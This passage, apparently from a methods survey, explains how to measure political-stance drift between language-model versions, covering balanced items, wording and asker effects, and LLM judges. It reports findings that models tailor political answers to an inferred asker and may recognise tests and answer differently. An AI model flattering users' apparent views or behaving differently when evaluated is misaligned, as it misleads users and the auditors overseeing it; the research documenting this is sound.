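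*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) measured the average gap on a five-point scale between forward items and reversed items, after flipping the reversed scores. The gap was close to zero for people, 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.6 for GPT-4. Under Meyer and colleagues' model, half of the gap is the bias in each answer, so scores on a questionnaire with only forward items would have fallen by 0.45 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 even if the trait had stayed the same. Closely related models can also differ greatly in how they respond to questionnaires in general. On Plisiecki and colleagues' shared dimension, the distance between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro was almost two thirds of the full range across 50 models.

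The usual test of invariance estimates α and λ from many respondents in each group. Two snapshots are only two respondents, so the test does not work for a single pair. Balanced items offer a partial solution. If f is a model's average answer to the forward items, r its average answer to the reversed items and m the midpoint of the scale, Meyer and colleagues estimate:

position = m + (f − r)/2

bias = (f + r)/2 − m

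Suppose a survey measures support for higher taxes on a scale from 1 to 5, and the older version averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reversed ones. Its estimated position is 4 and its bias is 0. If the newer version averages 4.5 and 3.5, its estimated position is 3.5 and its bias is 1. The forward items alone would have shown support rising by half a point, but the better estimate is that it fell by half a point. This correction removes a general tendency to agree or disagree, but it doesn't fix the problem of the two versions interpreting a question differently.

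### Questions that events should and should not affect

Some questions, such as how an election campaign is going, should get different answers over time. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) separated such questions from the others before they began testing. They put 573 election questions, each in 22 versions, to 12 models from July to November 2024, usually every day.

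Of these questions, 158 were "endogenous", meaning that the campaign should not affect the answers. One example is how important healthcare was as an issue before 2024. The other 415 were "exogenous", such as which candidate voters trust most on healthcare. Cen and colleagues added 32 baseline questions from tests of mathematics, general knowledge and medicine, which had nothing to do with the election. Comparing the three sets narrows down the cause of a change:

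| Answers that change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only those that events should affect | New information, usually from search |
| Those on the topic that events should not affect, but not the baseline | A change in how the model handles the topic, such as a new safeguard |
| All three sets | A general update to the model or service |

If a model has no search and its weights and settings stay the same, it cannot receive new information about events. Any lasting change in its answers, even to a question about current events, must therefore come from a change on the provider's side.

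The separation is less clean after a release change. The successor usually has newer training data, which may include later writing about earlier events. Wording can also tie a question to the present. The answer to "Should the country admit more immigrants?" depends on how many it admits now, so a model trained after a sharp cut in immigration could apply the same principle and answer differently. Naming a level or a principle in the question helps, though the meaning of a fixed level can also change. Smartvote's minimum wage of 4,000 francs becomes a more modest demand as prices rise.

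### Core, rotating and hidden items

A long series needs a fixed core of questions with the same wording and answer options in every wave. The core should mostly use questions that events do not affect, with statements balanced in both directions. Each question should have several fixed paraphrases, since *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that wording alone can change the result. Cen and colleagues kept their questions about Joe Biden after he left the presidential race in July 2024, because removing them would have broken the series, and added questions about Kamala Harris.

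A rotating part can cover new issues or spread a long questionnaire over several waves, but the blocks are rarely interchangeable enough to measure small changes. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) divided a 57-item value questionnaire into three blocks and tested them on 100 people. The blocks passed every test of equivalence within half a scale point, yet average scores on two blocks differed by up to 0.37 points. An investigator who used one block for the old version and another for the new could mistake that difference for drift. It is safer to measure change only on items that both versions answered.

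Replacing a core item requires the same snapshot to answer both the old and the new question. For example, a snapshot might support a policy in 60% of answers to the old question and 52% of answers to the new one. If its successor supports the policy in 45% of answers to the new question, support has fallen by 7 points, not 15. Ideally, both snapshots should answer both questions, because the gap between the questions may differ from version to version. This is easier with models than with people, since an older snapshot can answer new questions for as long as it remains available.

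Retired items should keep their identifiers. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) dropped some of its value trade-offs without renumbering the rest, so the numbering has gaps, but every saved answer still points to the right question.

Published questions can leak into training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models by hiding the key word in each item of four well-known questionnaires and asking the models to supply it. GPT-4o succeeded on 40% of items and GPT-5 on 79%. Some of these words are easy to guess, and the study had no comparison model that was certain never to have seen the questionnaires. But GPT-5 had also learned the scoring rules and, when told to aim for a particular score, missed it by only 0.1 points on average. A newer version may therefore recognise a test that an older one did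 not, which is another way invariance can fail.

The remedy is to keep some items private. Jung and colleagues reworded standard items, which changes the text but leaves the idea recognisable. New questions on the same topics give better protection. Referenda supply such questions, because a model cannot have learned the result of a vote held after its release. Barmettler found no significant difference between models' agreement with voters on referenda held before their release and on those held after, although two of the models had only eight later votes each.

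If a new version's answers change on the published core questions but not on the hidden ones, it may have learned the published questions. Hidden questions do not stay hidden indefinitely, because querying a hosted model sends them to its provider. Keeping questions hidden also prevents other researchers from checking the work. The investigator can reduce both problems by publishing each hidden question after a set number of waves and replacing it with a new one, with a period of overlap in which both are asked.

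## How wording and the apparent asker change the answers

A model's answer to the same question depends on how the investigator words it and who seems to be asking. These effects can change from one version to the next, which can look like a change in values. If they were the same size in every version, they would largely cancel out in a comparison.

### The "spinning arrow" and what came after it

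The best-known evidence of sensitivity to wording comes from *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. Röttger and colleagues gave two models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the 62 Political Compass propositions in ten nearly identical wordings. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4, on scales from −10 to 10. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions and Mistral on 14.

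They also asked for free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition. A general tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements would produce this result, so part of the gap may be response bias.

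Röttger and colleagues advised researchers to make "local rather than global claims" about a model's values, but thought that later models might be more stable, and some are. *MillStone* (2025) cites Moore and colleagues' finding that models with at least 34 billion weights made consistent value judgements across paraphrases, languages and question types, at times more consistent than people's. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues with five prompting techniques, and found that the models kept their stance on many issues and changed it on some. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Rozado's finding that a model also tends to lean the same way on different questionnaires. Even in the 2024 study, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings.

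The size of the lean is less robust. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that prompt phrasing can shift scores significantly, while the usual text-generation settings hardly affect them. This is a particular problem for drift studies, which usually look for a change in the lean's size.

### Answer format, option order and language

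Forcing a choice still works better on some models than others. In *Framing the Narrative*, described below, GPT-6 Luna gave a usable rating on every baseline survey question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so on 48%. Gemini's other replies were mostly overviews of the issue without a rating. For the study's seven open-weight models (those with published weights), multiple-choice and free-text answers fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of matched cases.

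The order of the answer options can make a model appear to hold political views it doesn't have. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, calculated that a model which always picked the first option on the Political Compass, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end. To cancel out such biases, they reversed the options, the answer labels or both, and averaged the results.

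After this correction, a model that answers at random, or always picks the same position or label, scores exactly in the centre and looks like a moderate. A model that always agrees can still score away from the centre, because agreement has a political meaning on the test. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the eight models tested, scored close to the centre. Only 50% of its economic answers leaned left, the level expected by chance, compared with 71% for Gemma 3 27B. A successor can therefore score further left than its predecessor just because it answers more consistently, so it helps to report consistency next to the score.

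Changing the language often moved these models by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point compass scale. The effect can be much larger on issues that concern a particular country. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had four models write about 60 issues involving the United States or China, in English and in Chinese. On the Chinese issues, the share of DeepSeek-V3's texts that were entirely positive rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese. For the American model Llama 3.3, it rose from 7.0% to 16.7%. Over all 60 issues, switching the language changed the distribution of stances slightly more than switching between American and Chinese models.

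### Loaded terms and premises

People on different sides of an issue use different words for it, so some changes of wording also carry a political signal. *Framing the Narrative*, by Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, tested such signals with POLI-SHIFT, a dataset covering ten models and ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one treatment, the researchers swapped one side's term for the other's, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", and left the rest of the question alone. In another, they added a premise, such as pressure on public services or migrants' contribution to economic growth.

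Answers to the two sides' versions of a question differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale when the versions used each side's terms, and by 1.14 points when they used each side's premises. The answers always shifted toward the side whose language the question used. Part of the premise effect may come from models agreeing with the premise itself, since the opposing premises were separate statements rather than two wordings of the same one.

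Swapping the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs in the multiple-choice format, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed in at most 0.9%. Because current models differ this much, an investigator cannot assume that a model and its successor will be equally affected by a loaded term.

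### Arguments for and against

A prompt can also contain an argument. In *PReSS*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) gave 12 models 19 economic statements from the Political Compass, each presented alone, with a supporting argument and with a counterargument. Another model wrote the arguments as rhetorical questions. The researchers called a stance stable if it stayed the same with both arguments and unstable if it reversed.

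The left-leaning models had unstable stances on 52% of topics. They also took a right-leaning position on 27.6% of topics, so a model's overall lean is weak evidence of its position on a single issue. Telling a model to answer as a left-leaning or right-leaning person rarely changed a stable stance. The models were mostly small, and several dated from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The classifier also had to label each answer as agreement or disagreement, so it could have counted a hedged reply as a reversal.

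The distinction is still useful for measuring drift. A different answer from version B is weak evidence of a lasting change if version A's stance on the topic already flips when someone adds an argument, and much stronger evidence if version A had held firm.

### Who seems to be asking

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, by Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel, is the most direct test of how the asker's identity affects an audit. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel for which they had Democrats' and Republicans' answers.

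When given no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the 500 panel questions that most divide the parties, 70–77% of a model's answers were closer to the Democrats' answers than to the Republicans'. Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated those questions with one line in front: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model answered more like Republicans than Democrats. On the Political Compass, five of the six models moved right of centre, while GPT-4o stayed on the left. The same line from a "progressive Democrat" had a much smaller effect.

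For the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked the models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". When the prompt had no line about the asker, the models named the option Democrats prefer 75% of the time and the option Republicans prefer 11% of the time.

| Line before the question | Answers closer to Democrats (500 questions) | Says the asker wants the Democratic answer (30 questions) |
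|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models who was probably posing the questions, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, a pollster, an academic or someone similar. They conclude that the usual audit prompt is not neutral, and that audits partly measure how models adjust their answers to suit an asker who seems to expect left-leaning ones.

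They do not claim that the left lean is an artefact or that it would vanish under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone can easily define such a prompt. They treat the models' statements about the asker as behaviour, which may not reflect how the models produce their answers. They also accept that some of the swing is probably instruction-following, since a model could read "As a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative answer. However, the answers also moved right, though by less, when the asker made no such request and claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

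### How far the ceiling explanation goes

By one measure of distance, the conservative line moved answers eight times as far as the progressive line. Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this to a ceiling effect, since the models already answer so far to the left that they have little room to move further. As evidence, they report that models that leaned further left moved further right under the conservative line (r = 0.80) and less far left under the progressive one (r = −0.79). If the models had a fixed ideology that resisted conservative cues, the most left-leaning ones should have moved right the least.

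The ceiling is plausible, but these correlations support it only weakly. With six models, a correlation of 0.80 falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Both correlated quantities also depend on the starting position. If every model ended up in the same place under the conservative line, the one that started furthest left would have moved the furthest. The figure of eight is unstable too, because it comes from dividing by a shift of only 0.010, and that shift was 0.000 when the researchers averaged four runs. It is safer to say that one effect was large and the other small.

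There is also reason to doubt that accommodation explains most of the default lean. The researchers tried three askers with no stated politics: a student doing civics homework, an "ordinary American" and a retiree with a mail survey. These askers changed the average distance from the Democrats' answers by at most 0.035, while the conservative Republican changed it by 0.47 on the same questions. If the models leaned left mainly to please an academic, the retiree should have received noticeably different answers. The models also placed the default asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. The simplest reading is that the models lean left when the asker's politics are unstated, and that a stated conservative identity overrides this.

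Free-text results further limit how much a ceiling can explain. Chalkidis gave GPT-5.4 mini realistic, model-written requests, on which its default answers were close to neutral and so had room to move either way. When users who favoured more immigration asked for information or an opinion, its answers moved 0.78 to 0.92 points towards their view, on a scale from −2 to 2. For users who wanted less immigration, its answers stayed near neutral. This is the reverse of Törnberg and Schimmel's pattern, although these users revealed their views through the request rather than a party label. A ceiling may explain the multiple-choice results, but the two studies together do not support a general rule that models accommodate conservatives more.

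### Identity and opinion are separate cues

Stating a user's political group can affect a model differently from stating the user's opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on 450 invented news events. They told the model the user's political group, added an opinion in the user's voice, or did both. Three judge models scored the replies from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

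Models whose replies shifted most with the user's identity tended to shift least with the user's stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5's replies to right-leaning and left-leaning identities differed by 15.8 points, but a stated opinion pushed its replies away from the user's view, with a gap of 5.2 points in the opposite direction. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 4.6 points for identities and 10.3 for opinions. Giving both cues together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The exact figures are uncertain because the judges' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63). But a test that used only stated opinions would have missed Kimi's tendency to adjust its replies to the user's identity.

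POLI-SHIFT varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education across 2,700 invented biographies. Only stated ideology had a large and consistent effect. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points on the five-point scale for the open-weight models, by 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and by 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5. On the first attempt, Haiku also refused conservative users 25.5% of the time and liberal users 16.2% of the time. Refusals can therefore distort the comparison of stances unless they are counted separately for each group of users.

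### When a fall in accommodation looks like drift

Suppose an investigator compares two versions of a model on a set of partisan questions. The invented figures below are the percentages of questions on which each version chose the left-coded answer.

| Apparent asker | Version A | Version B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 75% | 65% | −10 |
| Conservative | 30% | 62% | +32 |
| Progressive | 88% | 66% | −22 |
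| Average of the three | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gap between progressive and conservative | 58 points | 4 points | −54 |

An ordinary audit uses only the top row, so it would report that the model had moved ten points to the right. But a conservative user would find that it had moved sharply to the left, and the average over the three askers has not changed. Accommodation fell between the versions. Version A told people much more of what they seemed to want to hear than version B, which gives nearly the same answers to everyone.

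The average depends on how much weight each asker gets, so no single number can replace the separate rows. If half of all users give no hint of their politics and the rest split evenly between the two sides, the average falls from 67.0% to 64.5%.

POLI-SHIFT compared Google's Gemma 2 27B with its successor of the same size, Gemma 3 27B, and found that accommodation increased. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users grew from 1.11 to 1.47 points, while the effect of loaded terms on multiple-choice answers hardly changed. The comparison does not identify the cause, since the two models differ at several stages of training.

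### A grid of wordings and askers

The remedy is to ask every question in several wordings and on behalf of several askers, and to repeat the same combinations in every wave. A reasonable design would have five wordings: two paraphrases, each with the options in both orders, and one request for free text. It would have six askers: one who reveals nothing, one with no political affiliation, such as a student, a conservative and a progressive who state only their identity, and a conservative and a progressive who state only an opinion. With 100 questions and five runs of each combination, this comes to 15,000 replies per version.

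Osman and colleagues use a similar design to test the effect of wording. They ask the model five direct questions about each politician's post, on agreement, support, favourability, compatibility and alignment, and also have it reply to the post and comment on it.

If the full grid is too large to run, the investigator can sample from it. Debevc and colleagues drew 300 combinations from as many as 134,400, using a method that makes each language, instruction and option order appear nearly equally often. In a drift study, every version has to receive the same sample. Loaded terms should appear in matched pairs, and the investigator should report the gap between the answers to the two wordings as a separate result.

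The results form a profile: the default answer, the answer to each asker, the gap between opposing askers and the variation across wordings. Each part needs its own null test because the amount of noise differs between them. In Törnberg and Schimmel's repeated runs, answers to the conservative asker had an average standard deviation of 0.034, compared with 0.020 for default answers. A claim that the model has moved left or right is strongest when the answers to most askers move in the same direction. If the answers to opposing askers move closer together or further apart, the investigator should report a change in accommodation.

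### Models that recognise a test

A model may also answer differently if it recognises that it is being tested, perhaps by choosing the answers it expects to score well. Chalkidis cites work by Needham and colleagues showing that leading models can distinguish tests from ordinary use with some reliability. In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, 91% of the descriptions of the likely asker cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

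Models can also recognise free-text requests as tests. In Chalkidis's ranking of prompts by realism, models put the fill-in-the-blank ones first 15.5% of the time, compared with 24.7% for people. The models also agreed with one another far more than people did (0.65 against 0.21, where 1 is full agreement). Chalkidis says this does not show that recognising a test changes a model's answers. In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, announcing an AI audit changed the share of Democratic-leaning answers by no more than five points. Recognition may make little difference, or the models may have already recognised the test without the announcement.

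As with leaked questionnaires, a newer version may recognise the test more often than an older one, so that only its test answers change. An investigator can check for this by asking each version, in separate conversations, who is probably asking and why, and recording how often it mentions a test. A rise would be a reason for caution, though a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. The better safeguard is to include requests in the grid that closely resemble real ones and check whether the answers to those changed too.

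## Scoring answers for stance

The grid described above produces 15,000 replies per version. Few teams can read that many, so a program has to assign most of the stance labels. Its mistakes can hide a real change between versions or make it look as if one occurred when none did.

### From target to label

Scoring an answer for stance starts with identifying its target and what supporting that target means politically. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) sorts policy into eight directions. Supporting four of them, such as an expanded welfare state, counts as left-wing, and supporting the other four, such as law and order, counts as right-wing. A model that always took the left-wing side would therefore support four and oppose four, and averaging the raw labels would make it look undecided. To get a left–right score, the investigator has to flip the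 labels for one group of four before averaging.

The next step is to write label rules that define what counts as support, opposition, neutrality or refusal, with examples. Human coders and the program should use the same rules.

*Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) describes three families of scoring methods. A lexicon method looks up each word's score in a dictionary and averages the scores. If "good" has a score of 0.7 and "very" multiplies the next word's score by 1.15, "very good" scores 0.805. A supervised classifier is a smaller language model that researchers train on labelled examples. A generative model used as a judge can score answers from instructions alone.

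Lexicons measure sentiment, the emotional tone of a text, which is different from stance. Suppose a model answers, "It is cruel and shameful that the country still turns away families fleeing war." The tone is strongly negative, but the answer supports admitting more refugees. If a later version made the same case in warmer words, its sentiment score would change a lot even though its stance had not changed.

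Griswold and colleagues tested all three families on tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Models tuned on hand-coded tweets about the same candidate were the most accurate, especially when a tweet mentioned both men. The generative models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so the gap may be smaller with current models. A tuned classifier also suits long-running comparisons because its owner can keep it unchanged for years. But a classifier trained on one version's answers may do worse on a later version that writes differently.

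Bhatia and colleagues use GPT-4o as a judge. They give it the question, the answer and the topic, and ask it to choose between support, neutral and oppose. They record the probability it assigns to each option, so an ambiguous answer can count as 55% support and 45% neutral. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping only the top label, rather than all the probabilities, can materially affect the precision of later estimates.

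The last step is to have people label a random sample of the answers, then to compare their labels with the judge's. The labelers should not know which version produced an answer or how the judge scored it.

### How accurate the judges are

Two members of Bhatia's team checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's stance labels on 92% of them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label for 93.38% of 25,000 answers.

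Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score the answers. The two judges classified 93.9% of answers the same way, and their stance scores correlated at 0.92. On a sample of 700, the correlation with a human coder was only 0.74, although 78% of the scores were within one point of the human's on a scale from 0 to 10. High agreement between judges can therefore overstate their accuracy. Fu and colleagues reported a lower correlation of 0.63, but they used a deliberately hard sample, drawn from the condition in which their judges agreed least.

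Scoring errors distort results more when they favour one label. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, in *Cognitive Filter Bubble*, tested Llama 3 70B on texts whose stance was already known. It labelled 70% to 89% of them correctly, depending on the topic. On feminism, where it was least accurate, it recognised 42 of 50 opposing texts but only 28 of 50 supportive ones. It labelled 31% of the feminism texts as support, 54% as opposition and 15% as neutral, although they were evenly split between support and opposition.

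Models used as judges often label opinions "neutral" when they aren't. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small models label 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% opposed it. One model found opposition in 27.9% of the tweets and the other two each found it in 43.9%. All three overused the neutral label. Larger judges will probably do better, but this error is worth checking for because it makes firm opinions look moderate. The judge's instructions also affect the results. When Kotte let one of the models, Mistral, reason before answering, its figure rose from 43.9% to 53.9%. Adding language about safety and fairness lowered it to 37.1%.

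Many accuracy figures come from short posts, and long answers raise further problems. An answer can imply a stance without stating one, such as by giving four strong reasons for a policy and one weak reason against it. Coders can reasonably disagree about whether that answer supports the policy, so the scoring rules need to cover such cases. A long balanced answer may also give its verdict only in the last sentence. Bhatia and colleagues limit answers to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), which could cut off that verdict. *SICI* (2026) investigates which properties of a text make language-model classifiers fail.

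The judge may have political leanings of its own. *PoliticsBench* (2026) therefore averages the scores of Grok 4.1 (the furthest right in the paper's early tests), GPT-4.1 mini (the furthest left) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closer to the centre). As a check, the three judges scored one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced answer. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, the average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. The 15.5 could mean that the judges leaned left or that the balanced answer did, and one answer is too few to tell, but zero on a judge's scale is not necessarily neutral. If the judges shift every score by the same amount, the shift cancels out when an investigator compares two versions, but a shift that affects only balanced answers does not cancel out if one version gives more of them.

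### A model's value on a topic

Bhatia and colleagues, who wanted to follow models through training, define a model's value on a topic T as its average stance distribution:

v(T)ₛ = average of p(s | x, y, T) over all questions x on the topic and all sampled answers y

Here s is a stance (support, neutral or oppose), and p is the probability that the judge assigns to that stance. The result is three numbers that add up to 1. The drift magnitude for each stance is the difference between two versions, A and B:

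Mₛ = v_B(T)ₛ − v_A(T)ₛ

They use 50 questions on each of 11 topics and sample five answers to each question. The invented example below has two questions about immigration and two answers to each. The numbers are the probabilities of support, neutral and oppose, in that order.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, answer 1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 |
| Question 1, answer 2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
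| Question 2, answer 1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Question 2, answer 2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Value on the topic | 0.55, 0.375, 0.075 | 0.30, 0.575, 0.125 |

The drift is −0.25 for support, +0.20 for neutral and +0.05 for oppose. These three figures always add up to zero, and here most of the lost support moved to neutral. A single mean that scores support as +1, neutral as 0 and oppose as −1 would fall from 0.475 to 0.175 without showing how much of the lost support moved to neutral and how much to oppose.

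### Refusals, hedges and neutral answers

Bhatia and colleagues count an answer that avoids taking a stance as neutral. They later examined 500 texts with this label from WildChat, a training dataset of real chatbot conversations. Of these, 62% were refusal-style and 38% were balanced discussions. A rise in neutral answers could therefore mean that a model has become more even-handed or that it declines to answer more often.

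Timoneda instead sorts answers into three classes. An answer takes a position if the model presents a view as its own, even a moderate one such as "I think both sides have real merit". It asserts a default if it states one side as plain fact, as most answers on climate change did. Everything else is a refusal, including an overview of both sides that endorses neither. This avoids counting refusals as moderate opinions, but it puts a thorough overview in the same class as a flat "no comment".

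For a drift study, it is better to keep these outcomes apart:

| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support or opposition | Takes a side without serious reservations | "Yes, the country should admit more people." |
| Hedged support or opposition | Takes a side with conditions or doubts | "Probably yes, if housing can keep up." |
| Neutral | Discusses the issue without favouring a side | "Employers gain workers, but rents may rise." |
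| Refusal | Declines to discuss the issue | "I can't help with political questions." |

An answer that disclaims any opinion and then presents both sides counts as neutral. Clear and hedged support both count as support in the formula, and the investigator reports the share of hedged answers separately.

A mean stance can conceal a large change in refusals. Chalkidis averages only the answers that are not refusals, which makes little difference when models refuse 2% to 5% of requests. It matters much more in this invented comparison on 100 questions:

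| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 60 | 30 |
| Oppose | 40 | 20 |
| Refusal | 0 | 50 |
| Mean stance, leaving out refusals | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Mean stance, scoring refusals as 0 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

Version B refuses half the questions, but the answers it does give split in the same proportions as version A's. Leaving out refusals therefore makes the two versions look identical, while scoring refusals as 0 makes version B look more moderate.

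Refusals can also be selective. If version B refused all 40 questions on which version A had opposed the target, and 10 of those on which A had supported it, the mean of the remaining answers would rise to +1.0 even though no answer had changed sides. Comparing only the questions that both versions answered would show no change in stance, and the refusal rate would reflect the 50 refusals.

Timoneda found that DeepSeek V4 Flash refused to take a position on abortion 76% of the time. When it did take one, its average score ranged from 0.1 for strongly conservative users to 8.2 for strongly liberal ones, where 10 means legal in all cases. Scoring refusals at the midpoint of 5 made the model look moderate. Timoneda also compared two Grok releases and found a change that an average score would have missed.

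Timoneda tests whether refusals could explain a result by giving the refused answers the extreme scores that would weaken it most. In the invented example, version B's support could have been anywhere from 30% to 80% if it had answered every question. A shift that remains at both extremes cannot be caused by the refusals.

### When judge errors hide a shift

Two numbers describe a judge's errors on one label. Sensitivity is the share of truly supportive answers that the judge labels as support. Specificity is the share of all other answers that it correctly labels as something else. "Truly" here means according to human coders who follow the label rules. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the share of support that a judge will report on average:

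p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

θ is the true share, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity.

Suppose true support rises from 40% in version A to 50% in version B, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity. For version A, the judge correctly counts 36 of the 40 points of real support and wrongly adds 4.8 points from the other 60, so measured support is 40.8%. For version B, it is 45 + 4 = 49%. The measured rise is therefore 8.2 points instead of 10.

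Now suppose version B also hedges more, so the judge wrongly labels more of its supportive answers neutral and sensitivity falls to 75%. The judge then reports 37.5 + 4 = 41.5%, and the measured shift almost disappears.

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows step by step. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests:

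θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the error rates measured on version B, the correction gives (0.415 − 0.08) / 0.67 = 50%, the true figure. With those measured on version A, it gives 0.335 / 0.82 = 40.9%, which still misses the shift. The same judge's accuracy changed because the answers did, so every version needs its own human labels.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval for the difference well below zero.

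The formula's denominator, Youden's J, explains the failure. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models. Successive versions of one model may be more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but confirming this requires human labels.

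Opposite errors can also cancel out by accident. In Kotte's study, a model called Zephyr correctly estimated the share of hateful tweets at 43.0%, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. With those error rates, a true rise to 60% would appear as only 50.6%. Checking that a judge gets the total right for the older version is therefore not enough.

### When the judge changes

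A new judge can make an unchanged model appear to drift. If a judge with 75% sensitivity replaces the one with 90%, measured support in a version's answers falls from 49% to 41.5% when true support is 50%. On the abortion tweets Kotte studied, switching the judge from Zephyr to Mistral would have raised measured opposition from 27.9% to 43.9%.

The direction of the error is hard to predict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how the old and new versions of three open-weight judges scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially built test set, but the difference was small and uncertain on the main pool. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote a specific comment on each.

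Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating if a new judge's scores shift uniformly, and rescoring the old items if it ranks items differently. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is unusable for that task. In stance detection, this would be a judge that calls almost every answer neutral. About 200 calls on a fixed test set were enough to tell these cases apart. The test set should resemble the real material, because a judge's ability to distinguish items can depend on what it is scoring. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, could still distinguish between pieces of code.

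A newer judge is not reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no significant improvement in any of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases.

The simplest way to keep the judge fixed is to save an open-weight model's files, along with its instructions and settings. If a provider retires a hosted judge, researchers can fall back on rescoring the whole archive of answers with the replacement.

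For continuous monitoring, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds a fixed set of human-labeled "anchor" items, which the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The items and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's judges scored quality, but the same design would work for stance. However, anchors taken from older versions cannot show that the judge misreads a new version's hedged answers, so fresh human labels are still needed.

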